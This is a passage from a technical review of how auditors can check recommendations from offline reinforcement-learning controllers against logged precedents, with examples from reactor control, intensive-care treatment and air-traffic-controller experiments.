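The candidate at (0.5, 0.3) lies inside the triangle formed by the three cases, and its value is 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 10.6. The other candidate lies outside, and the nearest point of the triangle is (0.75, 0.25), which has a value of 11.5. The controller rejects the second candidate despite its higher value because its residual exceeds the limit of 0.1, and recommends the first. The auditor receives the three log rows and their weights, and can redo the calculation by hand.

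Sun and colleagues also show that the value from the cases can differ from that of the linear function by at most the residual times the steepest slope of l. Here that slope is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5, so the limit for the rejected candidate is 0.95, and the actual difference is 0.9. Because both values rely on the learned belief space, this limit does not apply to their error relative to what the reactor would do.

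In their experiments, Sun and colleagues ranked the candidates by residual and normally kept the half with the smallest residuals, rather than setting a limit on distance. In a familiar state this removes the more speculative actions, but in a state unlike anything in the log, 50 of the 100 candidates still pass even if all of them lie far outside their hulls. An auditor therefore needs the residual itself, and a plant would need an absolute limit above which the controller makes no recommendation.

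The residual can at least serve as a warning. Sun and colleagues tested it on a simulated walking robot, where it stayed close to zero during steady walking. When they added random noise to the motor commands after 500 steps, the residual rose clearly and the reward fell.

### Results with the pendulum, the maze and hospital patients

In the main test, Pendulum-Het, a controller applies torque to swing a pendulum up and balance it. In half of the recorded data the torque acts in reverse, much as two patients may respond differently to the same drug. The controller has to infer from the history which version it is facing. Scores closer to zero are better.

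| Controller | 100,000 logged steps | 300,000 | 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Offline Controller | −1.39 | −1.25 | −0.6 |
| Model-based control | −1.5 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| Reinforcement learning with Q-values | −4.1 | −11.95 | −15.27 |
| Imitation | −423 | −225 | −127 |
| Nearest case | −557 | −690 | −513 |
| Several nearest cases (kNN) | −849 | −671 | −646 |
| Average of the logged runs | −308 | −246 | −209 |

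The case-based controller matched the best controller that cannot cite cases. With the smallest log, their difference was well within the variation across repeated runs. Copying neighbours did worse than the average logged run, probably because two cases with the same angle and speed may need opposite torques. Sun and colleagues describe 100,000 steps as low-data, but that is five times the roughly 20,000 rows Chan and colleagues had from 100 reactor start-ups.

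Success depended on the residual filter. Using the log of 300,000 steps, Sun and colleagues varied the share of candidates that passed the filter.

| Share of candidates kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 30% | −2.05 |
| 50% | −1.25 |
| 90% | −503 |
| 100% (no filter) | −853 |

Without the filter, the controller failed almost completely, even though it could still list cases and weights for every action it took, so citing cases does not show that a recommendation is good. The number of cases the software searched also mattered. The controller scored −670 with one case, −510 with ten and −1.25 with 20. It could not balance the pendulum using a single precedent, which an auditor might prefer because it takes less time to read.

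The maze experiment shows how an auditor could trace a sequence of decisions. Four agents had each recorded 250 runs between different points, but none had travelled from the new start to the new goal. The controller had to follow one agent's runs to a gate in the middle and another's from there to the goal. A plot of the cited cases shows which agent's runs supported each step, with the switch from one agent to the other at the gate. With the original log, the controller reached the goal in 92 of 100 attempts.

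Sun and colleagues then varied how often the log included one agent's runs, which led through the upper gate. The controller went through that gate 42 times out of 100 with the original log, 76 times with four copies of each of these runs, and 17 times with only a quarter of them. The copies changed how often the controller took this route even though they added no new evidence. An engineer who merges two overlapping archives could therefore change the recommendations without noticing, so an auditor at a plant would need the exact log that the controller searched, including duplicates.

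The test on real data used records of more than 6,000 patients in the general wards of a Californian hospital. The only decision was whether to use an oxygen therapy device. Because this log has no rewards, the controller imitates the doctors. It compares only conditions and histories, and predicts the treatment as a weighted average of the treatments in the cited cases. It predicted the doctors' decisions about as accurately as a neural network did. This result does not show whether the patients benefited.

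The hull was also useful here because the cases surrounding an unusual patient may include some with the device and some without, so the doctor can see that the log supports both decisions. The patient's nearest neighbours may all have had the same treatment because they all lie on one side of the patient, and then the doctor would get no warning.

Speed and problem size limit where the method could work. On Sun and colleagues' computer, finding the hulls for 100 candidates took up to ten seconds per decision, which is fast enough for a reactor with half-hour steps but may be too slow for an air traffic controller. Random candidates also stop working when an action has many parts. On the walking robot, which has 24 readings and four motor commands, the controller scored −90 with random candidates and 277 with candidates proposed by an imitation policy. The imitation policy alone scored 209.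 When the imitation policy proposes the candidates, the auditor can see cases that support the chosen action but not cases that support the choice of candidates.

### Whether the cited cases are precedents

The Accountable Offline Controller lets others, in principle, read the logged cases behind a recommendation and dispute whether they are similar enough, as lawyers do with precedents. But a learned network determines which cases count as similar. It is trained only to predict values, so it may place two situations close together because their values are the same, even if the temperatures and valve openings differ greatly. For example, it might place a 95% opening in the current state among cases in which operators opened the valve to 80% in a much hotter reactor. The residual would then be zero, although nobody has tried a 95% opening in this state. The network extrapolates to place an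 untried action, so the residual can be distorted by the extrapolation error it is supposed to detect.

A related problem arises if the feed rate hardly varied in the log, because the network then had no chance to learn that it matters. With the feed at half its normal rate, the controller might cite 60% openings at normal feed and report a small residual. An auditor should therefore compare the original readings of the cited cases with the current readings, and not rely on distances in the belief space. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), which traces unsatisfactory answers by language models to sets of training examples, warns that the explanation can be inaccurate in the opposite situation, when even the nearest example is far away.

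The controller may recommend an action that nobody has taken. It draws candidates at random from a continuous range, so it might recommend a valve opening of 71.3% and support it with cases at 60% and 80%. This is reasonable if the reactor responds smoothly between those settings, but less so if, for example, the coolant starts to boil in the jacket at some opening in between. The auditor has evidence of how the reactor responded at 60% and 80%, but has to assume how it would respond at 71.3%.

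A weighted average can also hide how much the outcomes differed. In the small example, the three cases had values of 8, 12 and 10. With the same weights, values of 50, 0 and 2 would also average 10.6, but an operator would view that recommendation very differently. Sun and colleagues advise caution when the outcomes of the cited cases vary widely. The auditor should also check where the values came from, because a recorded return depends on the operator's later decisions, not the controller's. For more complicated tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the recorded return with a learned Q-value, so the auditor would then be looking at estimates attached to real cases.

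Finally, the controller selects cases because they surround the candidate, so it can miss cases that count against it. If an operator once opened the valve to 70% in a similar state and the reactor overheated, that case may lie just outside the minimal hull and be left out. An auditor would have to search the log for other nearby cases, especially ones with bad outcomes.

Sun and colleagues did not test whether people could use the cited cases to find a bad recommendation. No published experiment appears to have used planted errors to test any of the methods discussed here. The nearest equivalent is a small study of a technique that traces a decision to the agent's training data.

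### Tracing a decision to its training data

The cases that the Accountable Offline Controller cites are part of its calculation. Most agents do not consult the log once training is over, so an investigator has to work out afterwards which parts of it shaped a decision. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do this by removing data and training the agent again. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as one reactor start-up. Their method has five steps:

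1. A neural network summarizes each trajectory as a list of numbers.
2. Software groups similar trajectories into clusters.
3. It also computes a summary of the whole log, and of the log without each cluster.
4. Engineers retrain the agent once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out and keeping everything else the same.
5. For the decision in question, they compare the action of each retrained agent with the original action. The method attributes the decision to the cluster whose removal changed the action most. If several clusters tie, it picks the one whose removal changed the summary of the log least.

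Engineers might find that the valve agent stops recommending 80% only when they remove the summer start-ups. An auditor would then check whether the cooling water was unusually warm in those runs. A search for similar cases might miss this connection, because the influential data can come from quite different states. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, in a small maze, runs that never passed through the agent's current square had influenced its move there.

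The method can miss evidence that the log contains twice. If summer and winter start-ups each support an opening of 80%, removing either group leaves the recommendation unchanged, so the method doesn't identify either as support.

The published results also raise doubts about how well the method works on larger problems. In the maze, removing a cluster changed the agent's action in 2% to 14% of the states, and only three of the ten clusters ever received an attribution. In the video game Seaquest, removing any one of the eight clusters changed about 90% of the actions. If nearly every action changes no matter which data are removed, the change does little to identify the data responsible. An auditor would also need to know how many actions change when engineers retrain on the complete log from a different random starting point.

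In the same game, two clusters accounted for 57% of the attributions. They were the only two whose removal raised the agent's estimated value at the start of the game. They were also the two whose removal changed the summary of the log least, which is the criterion for breaking ties. The tie-breaking rule may therefore have determined many of the attributions.

In the user study, ten people who knew the maze well chose the trajectory that best explained a given move by the agent. The options included a random trajectory and one from another cluster. In 70% of cases, participants chose a trajectory to which the method had attributed the move. In another task, they selected every trajectory they considered relevant. Nine of the ten included one of the attributed trajectories, but participants picked another attributed trajectory about as often as a random one.

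Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the remaining 30% as cases where people failed to identify what influenced the agent, and conclude that people need such a tool. This assumes that the attributions are correct, which the study could not establish. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work. They found the original experiments too limited to support the claim that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories, and found that the other main claims held only in part.

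Later work attributes decisions to smaller units than whole trajectories. A reactor start-up includes heating, a transition and steady operation, so an auditor learns little when a decision is attributed to the entire run. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) divide the log into short segments and group these into behaviours, such as moving down or refilling oxygen in the game Seaquest. They then train a separate imitation model on each behaviour and attribute a decision to the behaviour whose model predicts the action most similar to the agent's.

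This gives the auditor shorter extracts and avoids retraining the agent for every cluster. But Rishav and colleagues only find the behaviour that the action most resembles, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues test whether the agent would have acted differently without the data. An agent can produce a familiar action for an unrelated reason, so an auditor should not read such a match as evidence that the segment caused the recommendation.

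Other successors are less closely tied to operators' logs. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) attributes the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error to experience the agents collected themselves. It can therefore help engineers debug an agent trained in a simulator, but it cannot provide a precedent from an operator's actions. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory-based explanations to agents with several objectives, which would be relevant to a plant that balances temperature against energy.

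### A policy small enough to read

Engineers can reduce the log to a table that an auditor can read in full before anyone uses the agent, instead of retrieving cases for each decision. *Trustworthy and Explainable Offline Reinforcement Learning by Inferring a Discrete-State Discrete-Action MDP* (Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) starts from the principle that an agent for a risky industrial plant should only take actions that at least one of the logged controllers would have taken. The agent only chooses which logged way of operating to use in each situation.

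A neural network first sorts the logged actions into a small number of policies, without being told who or what produced them. Another network divides the states into a few regions. For each region, software records how often each policy led to each of the other regions and what reward it earned. It then calculates the best policy for every region. A search procedure repeats this with many divisions and keeps the one with the highest average value.

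One test was to move a point to the centre of a tabletop without letting it fall off. The log contained four diagonal movements, chosen regardless of where the point was. The method found all four, although its settings allowed for six, and learned which to use in each part of the tabletop. It scored an average of 91.3 out of 100. TD3+BC, the method that penalizes distance from the log, scored 20 and steered towards the wrong place. The candidate policies' predicted returns agreed fairly well with their actual returns (R² of 0.73), which gives an auditor some reason to trust the values in the table.

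The other test was closer to a real plant. It used a simulated gas turbine whose controller has two settings, called gains. One sets how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, and the other sets how strongly it reacts to the accumulated error. The log held six runs, each with a different fixed pair of gains. The resulting policy fits in two rows.

| Phase | Gain for current error | Gain for accumulated error |
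|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 | 2 |
| Afterwards | 2 | 0.5 |

A control engineer can judge this policy immediately, and Steckelmacher and Nowé argue that it makes sense because errors are larger during start-up. Both pairs of gains appear in the log, so an auditor can look up a complete run with each. But every logged run kept the same gains throughout, so none shows the recommended switch. The simulation did not allow gains to change during a run either, so Steckelmacher and Nowé could not test the policy, and there is no evidence of how well it works.

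### Decision regions in intensive care

The method described here that came closest to an actual audit was designed for patients with hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used records of 15,653 intensive care stays and reduced treatment to four options: fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both, or neither. The agent makes recommendations only where doctors had treated similar patients in different ways.

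The similarity between two patients x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²)

where w contains a weight for each reading and ⊙ multiplies each reading by its weight. Identical patients have a similarity of 1. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the doctors' treatment decisions. Two patients are therefore similar if doctors tend to treat them alike, whereas Sun and colleagues' controller treats cases as similar if they have similar prospects. The two definitions can produce different precedents. If operators had never paid attention to the feed rate, a measure trained on their actions would ignore it too, while one trained on outcomes could still learn that it matters.

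A treatment counts as an option if at least 20 neighbours with a similarity of 0.95 or more received it, a rule much like SPIBB's minimum number of cases. Where at least two treatments qualify, the software groups the patients' states into *decision regions*. It splits a region further if the patients who received different treatments also had markedly different readings, since otherwise it might compare sicker patients with healthier ones. This process produced 19 regions from 102,844 hourly records.

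Limiting the agent to common treatments made it easier to evaluate from the log. With importance sampling, the new policies had an effective sample size (a measure of how much of the data contributes to an estimate) of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts with the same data reached a few hundred at most. The estimates favoured the new policies, but Zhang and colleagues stress that such estimates cannot show that a treatment strategy is effective or even safe.

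They therefore examined the recommendations region by region. For each region, a chart shows the average readings, how often doctors chose each treatment, and what happened to the patients afterwards. They compared three policies, each trained with a different reward.

| Region | Patients | Recommendation | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Borderline blood pressure, other readings not worrying | No treatment, under two of the three policies | Plausible, although doctors tended to give vasopressors |
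| 6 | Already on high doses of both treatments, and needing extra oxygen | Fluids and vasopressors | Doubtful, because more fluid could enter the lungs |
| 17 and 18 | The most severe hypotension | No treatment, under two of the three policies | Needs investigation, because the outcome was likely to be poor with any treatment |

An audit should catch errors like the recommendation for regions 17 and 18. If most of the sickest patients die whatever their doctors do, the agent may learn that treatment brings little benefit and advise against it. A reader can find this error by checking 19 regions, but would be unlikely to find it in a network that gives separate advice for every combination of 123 variables. In response to feedback from clinicians, Zhang and colleagues also added readings that the clinicians considered important and restricted the analysis to patients with an average arterial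 pressure below 65 mmHg.

The inspection found doubtful recommendations, but it did not measure how many it missed or how long it would take a clinician outside the project. It also could not determine who was right when the agent and the doctors disagreed. Zhang and colleagues read the notes on 50 patients with such disagreements and found general plans, such as reducing a vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for the specific treatments.

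## What the log can hide from an auditor

A cited case can mislead the auditor who checks it, even if it is genuine and closely resembles the current state. The log may omit the operator's reason for an action, include a mistake that operators often make, contain hardly any emergencies, or describe equipment that the plant has since replaced. The agent may also combine familiar actions into a sequence that no operator has tried. Each of these problems has a partial remedy.

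### Unrecorded reasons

Suppose that the cooling-water pump was faulty during 8 of the 10 openings to 80% in the valve log, and that the plant did not log the fault. The operators opened the valve wide because too little water was coming through.

| | Openings to 80% | Ended well | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump faulty | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Pump working | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Visible in the log | 10 | 4 | 40% |

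The auditor sees a success rate of 40%, which does not match the rate for either a working pump or a faulty one. They might reject sound advice when the pump works, and they would expect too much of the advice when it is faulty. Two successes are too few to show that 80% is safe with a working pump, and the auditor cannot tell which two cases to look at.

The pump fault is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Confounders can also make an action look too good, for example if operators opened the valve wide only when the cooling water was unusually cold. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) write in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that doctors rely on what they see and what patients tell them, which medical records rarely contain in coded form. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable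 Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of doctors who withdraw treatment from some dying patients to keep them comfortable. They warn that an agent that learns from incomplete records may withdraw treatment from other patients too.

The bias can grow quickly with the number of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect at all. Half of the runs end well for a hidden reason, and the decision-makers choose action A more often in those runs. If they choose it 60% of the time in the good runs and 40% in the others, then 98% of the runs in which they chose A ten times in a row end well. Even with unlimited data, an auditor would conclude that always choosing A almost guarantees success, although the true rate is 50% whatever anyone does.

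One remedy is to calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The analyst sets a limit Γ on how much the hidden reason can multiply the odds of choosing an action, then computes the worst result consistent with the log. A Γ of 1 means no hidden influence, and the example above has a Γ of 2.25. Namkoong and colleagues tested this on simulated sepsis patients, using data generated with a Γ of 5 and assuming that a hidden reason affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. Their method still showed that antibiotics were better for values of Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75.

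The pump fault would affect decisions far too strongly for this method. If the pump was faulty in 16 of the 200 cases, operators chose 80% in half of those and in about 1% of the rest, which gives a Γ of about 91. The method therefore works better for reasons that shift decisions moderately than for reasons that largely determine them. The auditor also can't get the right value of Γ from the log, and has to ask the operators how much unrecorded information influences them.

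Recording the reason is better, or at least recording a *proxy*, a measurement that varies with it. The pump's power consumption might be one. In simulated pricing and advertising tasks, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that policies corrected with proxies kept earning high rewards as confounding increased, while standard policies got worse. But someone has to suspect the pump before they can choose a proxy for it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can verify that the data contain every confounder.

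The action column can also be wrong. If the valve sticks, the log may show a command of 80% when the valve opened only to 65%. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) uses the next state as evidence of the true action, and tests this method in simulations and on sepsis records.

Engineers can also lose information that the log does contain. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 groups, trained an agent to choose among 25 treatment combinations, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new agents agreed with the first on only 26% of treatments. An auditor given precedents from one grouping should therefore check whether another grouping would have supported different advice.

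### Repeated errors

If the operators who opened the valve to 50% were all following the same written procedure, the log contains one judgement repeated 120 times, and a mistake in the procedure would appear well supported. An auditor could detect the mistake from the outcomes only if some operators tried something else and the harm appeared soon enough for plant staff to connect it with the action.

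The agent can add to the problem once it is in use. If operators spend a year following its advice to choose 60%, each acceptance becomes another precedent for 60%. The log has to mark which actions followed a recommendation so an auditor can exclude them when looking for independent support.

SPIBB, the method that copies past practice wherever it has too few cases, assumes that past practice is safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove this assumption by combining it with a shield. Their method works as follows:

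1. Software estimates from the log how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and puts an interval around each estimate.
2. Engineers specify which states are unsafe and which are targets.
3. For each action, the software computes the chance of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. It assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest available actions afterwards.
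4. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit, and SPIBB chooses among the rest. The share of decisions that a blocked action had in past practice is divided equally among the allowed ones.

If the calculated risk of a 50% opening exceeded the limit, the shield would block it even with 120 precedents. An auditor can examine the list of unsafe states and the risk limit without relying on the operators' habits.

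The shield comes with a guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, every action it allows is within the risk limit. The confidence was 90% in the experiments. The guarantee depends on the width of the intervals, which extend on either side of the estimate by

η = √[ ln(2/δ) / (2N) ]

where N is the number of logged cases and δ is the permitted chance of error for one transition (a step from one state to another). To cover the whole model, the method divides the total permitted error of 10% among all transitions. With 1,000 transitions, δ is 0.0001.

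| Logged cases of an action | Margin on either side of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 (opening to 80%) | 70 percentage points |
| 70 (opening to 60%) | 27 |
| 120 (opening to 50%) | 20 |
| 12,400 | 2 |

If an action could lead directly to an unsafe state and the risk limit is 2%, the shield would need about 12,400 cases to allow it, even if none had ended badly. For one action alone, 149 cases without an accident would be enough at 95% confidence. The shield needs more because it covers all transitions at once and uses a simple formula. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods may give narrower intervals.

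The tests of the shield used four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a maze game with about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it. In a task about crossing a frozen lake, agents trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The past practice in these tests was poor, with at least 50% of actions chosen at random, and 95% in one task. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much a shield would improve on experienced operators.

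An auditor should also check where the guarantee applies, because in states where no action is within the limit, the software allows the least risky action and any others close to it. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that took a 2% risk at each of ten steps could face a total risk of about 18%. The intervals come from the log, so an unlogged pump fault can make them wrong no matter how many cases it contains.

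### Rare emergencies

Operators have the least experience with emergencies and may most need advice during them, but the log has few precedents. If an emergency has occurred three times and the same action worked each time, the action's true failure rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence).

An agent may even recommend doing less in an emergency because nobody has tried doing less. Gottesman and colleagues trained agents on the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively and many still die, so the records showed poor results for aggressive treatment and contained no data on what happens without it. The agents therefore rated the untried option more highly. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes a learned policy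 that recommended less aggressive treatment for severe sepsis.

Requiring a minimum number of precedents would block this advice but leave the operator without a recommendation. The shield would be of little help either, because with three cases its intervals are so wide that it can hardly distinguish safe from unsafe actions. A plant can instead switch to a fixed emergency procedure when coverage is too low, and justify that procedure by engineering analysis, drills or simulation. The auditor then has to check a different kind of evidence, and the plant has few real emergencies to test a simulator against.

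### New sequences of familiar steps

Suppose the agent recommends a valve opening of 60% at ten consecutive steps, and each recommendation matches 35% of the logged choices in that state. Each step has plenty of precedents, but if the choices are independent, only about 28 runs in a million (0.35¹⁰) contain the whole sequence. An auditor would need about 360,000 runs to find ten examples.

Small errors also accumulate over a sequence, because a single mistake can take the process into a state that the log does not cover. Levine and colleagues describe a theorem about an agent that imitates a log containing only the best actions. If the agent chooses wrongly in 1% of the logged states and learns from the log alone, the bound on its errors over 100 decisions is about 100, so every decision could be wrong. The 1% error rate no longer applies once the agent leaves the logged states. If it could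 also learn the best actions in the states it reaches itself, the bound would be about 1.

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would perform, using data recorded under a different policy. It would be very useful to an auditor, because it promises a result for the whole sequence without a trial on the plant. For complete runs, the basic importance-sampling estimate is

V = (1/N) · Σ wₙ · Rₙ, with wₙ = Π [ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ) ]

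Here N is the number of logged runs and Rₙ is the total reward of run n. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of the logged action (π) divided by the operators' probability of it (b), as for a single decision. Π multiplies the ratios for all steps of the run.

If the new policy always chooses 60%, a step where the logged action was also 60% has a ratio of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, and any other step has a ratio of zero. A run that matches at all ten steps has a weight of about 36,000, and all other runs have a weight of zero. In a log of 1,000 runs, there is a 97% chance that no run matches, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one run matches and it earned a reward of 12, the estimate is 435. The formula gives the right answer on average over many logs, but an auditor has only one log.

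Several variants reduce this variation, at a price:

- *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights. The single matching run would then give an estimate of 12, which is plausible but rests on one run.
- *Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. However, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that this does not always reduce the variation.
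- *Doubly robust* estimates add a model of the expected rewards. They are correct on average if either the model or the assumed behaviour policy is right, but an auditor may be unable to confirm either.

Gottesman and colleagues compared four estimators on their sepsis data, in which a patient's record contained up to 20 decisions. Survival counted as 100 and death as −100. The unweighted estimates were spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider than this. The weighted estimates were more realistic, but did not clearly separate the agent's policy from the doctors' decisions, random treatment or no treatment. An estimate from a model of the process was more stable but far too optimistic. It was about 70 for the agent's policy, although with discounting, a score of 50 implied no deaths.

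Reducing the number of decisions makes more runs match. If only three of the ten valve steps counted as decisions, about 43 runs in 1,000 would match. Zhang and colleagues, who limited their blood pressure agent to situations where doctors disagreed, also merged consecutive hours in the same situation into a single decision. But merging removes detail that an auditor might need. If a patient received fluids and then vasopressors within one situation, the merged data show that the patient received both, but not in which order.

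### Finding the records that an estimate depends on

An estimate does not have to rely on complete matching runs. *Fitted Q-evaluation* works out the value of an action step by step, using similar logged transitions from any run. This makes better use of the log, but a few unusual rows can then affect the result for many other states. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find these rows and show them to experts. For each row j, they compute

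influence = |V without row j − V| / |V|

The influence is greatest for rows that have few neighbours and lead to unusually high or low rewards. With a threshold of 5%, there are three possible results:

- If no row exceeds the threshold, the estimate appears stable, although it could be wrong for other reasons.
- If some rows exceed it, experts judge whether those rows show a typical response. They can correct or remove faulty rows and repeat the calculation.
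- If an influential row leads to a state where the log has no similar case of the new policy's next action, the log cannot support an evaluation.

Often all the rows in a chain have the same influence, because removing any one of them breaks the chain. The expert then needs to see only one of those rows.

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the method on simulated cancer patients, where they knew the true value of the policy.

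| Simulated data | Result of the check | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data, predictable responses | No influential rows | Under 1% |
| Too little data | Evaluation impossible | 38% |
| Somewhat variable responses | Influential rows that look typical | 8% |
| Highly variable responses | Influential rows that look atypical | 23% |

The result matched the quality of the estimate in all four cases, but no expert took part. The researchers assumed that a clinician would accept the typical rows and reject the atypical ones.

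The researchers then worked with an intensive care doctor on real records of patients with low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation was itself anchored, because it recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar logged states. Of 6,863 rows from 346 patient stays, the method flagged six. One row, which alone had an influence of 29%, showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise stable and alert. The doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. In another flagged case, a patient suddenly deteriorated but appeared to receive treatment only at the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected these two rows, neither exceeded the threshold.

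The test found real errors, and the doctor had to examine only six rows. It does not show how many errors remained among the other 6,857 rows, or whether a second doctor would have agreed.

The method is less likely to catch errors that many rows share. If an auditor applied it to the 40% success rate for valve openings to 80%, removing any one of the ten cases would change the rate by at least 11%. The method would flag all ten, and an operator who remembered the faulty pump might recognize the problem. But suppose a hidden fault had affected dozens of the 120 openings to 50%, and half of the 120 had ended well. Removing any one case would change the success rate by less than 1%, so the method would flag none.

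### Changed equipment and procedures

A log can be correct and complete but out of date because the plant has changed. If engineers replace the cooling valve with a larger one that passes a third more water at every setting, opening it to 60% has the same effect as opening the old one to 80%. Opening it to 80% passes more water than the old valve could when fully open. A search of the log still finds ten precedents for 80%, but they all involved less water, so the action is effectively new.

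Recording the coolant flow as well as the valve position would expose this particular change. More generally, each row needs a reference to the equipment and procedures in use at the time, so that an auditor can exclude cases that no longer apply. Excluding cases quickly reduces the evidence. If the plant installed the new valve after 180 of the 200 cases and the operators kept the same habits, the remaining 20 would include about twelve openings to 50%, seven to 60% and one to 80%. None of these settings would meet a minimum of 20 cases, so SPIBB would copy the operators.

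Old cases can still be useful if engineers know what has changed. The new valve alters the flow at each setting, but the reaction releases the same heat as before. Liao and colleagues use this idea to combine data from several sources, such as different hospitals, plants or periods. A diagram of causes and effects marks which relationships may differ between each source and the place where the agent will work. The method takes each relationship from a source where it still holds, and corrects for confounders using proxies or similar measurements. The evidence so far is limited to mathematical guarantees and numerical experiments. If the diagram omits a change, such as the new valve, the method may use outdated cases as if they still applied.

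Some changes, such as a catalyst's loss of activity, are gradual and have no clear date. Cases may therefore be slightly misleading after a month and seriously misleading after a year. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller that continually updates the parameters of its process model to account for such changes. This keeps its recommendations current, but each update gives the plant another version to store.

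## Experiments with air traffic controllers

Operators may like advice that repeats past practice, whether or not it was sound. Three European projects tested how air traffic controllers respond to such advice, including advice copied from their own earlier decisions. The researchers measured acceptance, agreement, response time and similar reactions, but did not ask anyone to audit a recommendation.

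They use *conformance* to mean the match between a recommendation and how an operator, or a group of operators, would have solved the problem. In all three projects the problem was a *conflict*, in which two aircraft are on course to pass closer together than the rules allow. The minimum distance for aircraft at the same altitude between airports is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 km). A controller can turn either aircraft, send it ahead of or behind the other, or change its speed, so a conflict often has several safe solutions and no agreed best one.

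### MUFASA: disguised replays

A controller who rejects advice from a program that imitates controllers may dislike machine advice, or the program may have imitated badly. The MUFASA project ruled out the second possibility by using no algorithm. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports early results, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the full account.

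Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. About three weeks later they handled the same traffic again with what they believed was an automated adviser, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different solution. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognized the replays.

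| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Agreement (in standard deviations from the mean) | +0.23 | −0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The colleague's solution was also a logged operator action, so these are not differences between anchored and unanchored advice. An agent trained on the controllers' combined log could have recommended either solution and cited a real case for it.

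Traffic density affected acceptance almost as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin first suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice, but later argues that they did evaluate it and were satisfied. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because all the advice was safe and the researchers had told the controllers that it would always solve the conflict. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether controllers are more likely to accept wrong advice when it resembles their own way of working.

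The controllers also rejected many of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project, puts the number at 61 of 256 (23.8%), while Westin gives 64 (25%). One possible reason is that the simulation continued after each conflict, so controllers could see how their solutions worked out and may have decided against using them again. An auditor who finds a precedent in a log therefore cannot assume that even the operator who set it still considers it a good one.

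### Three possible causes

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested three explanations for these rejections: bias against machines, a display that made the advice hard to understand, and inconsistency in the controllers' own decisions. Nine trainees and five experienced controllers from three Swedish control centres took part. They all solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, among other traffic, and returned two weeks later to receive advice.

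To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and the rest from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, rejecting only a controller's own solution labeled as automation. With acceptance this high, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of the label or conformance. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

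Two of the five also admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. One said there was "no reason to distrust" the suggestions. A plant or control centre that logged these responses would record 19 acceptances but not the disagreement.

The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. Both marked the headings that would lead to a conflict, but one did so only for the aircraft's current speed and the other for every available speed. Trainees said the fuller version made it easier to understand the reasoning behind a solution, but they accepted advice equally often with both.

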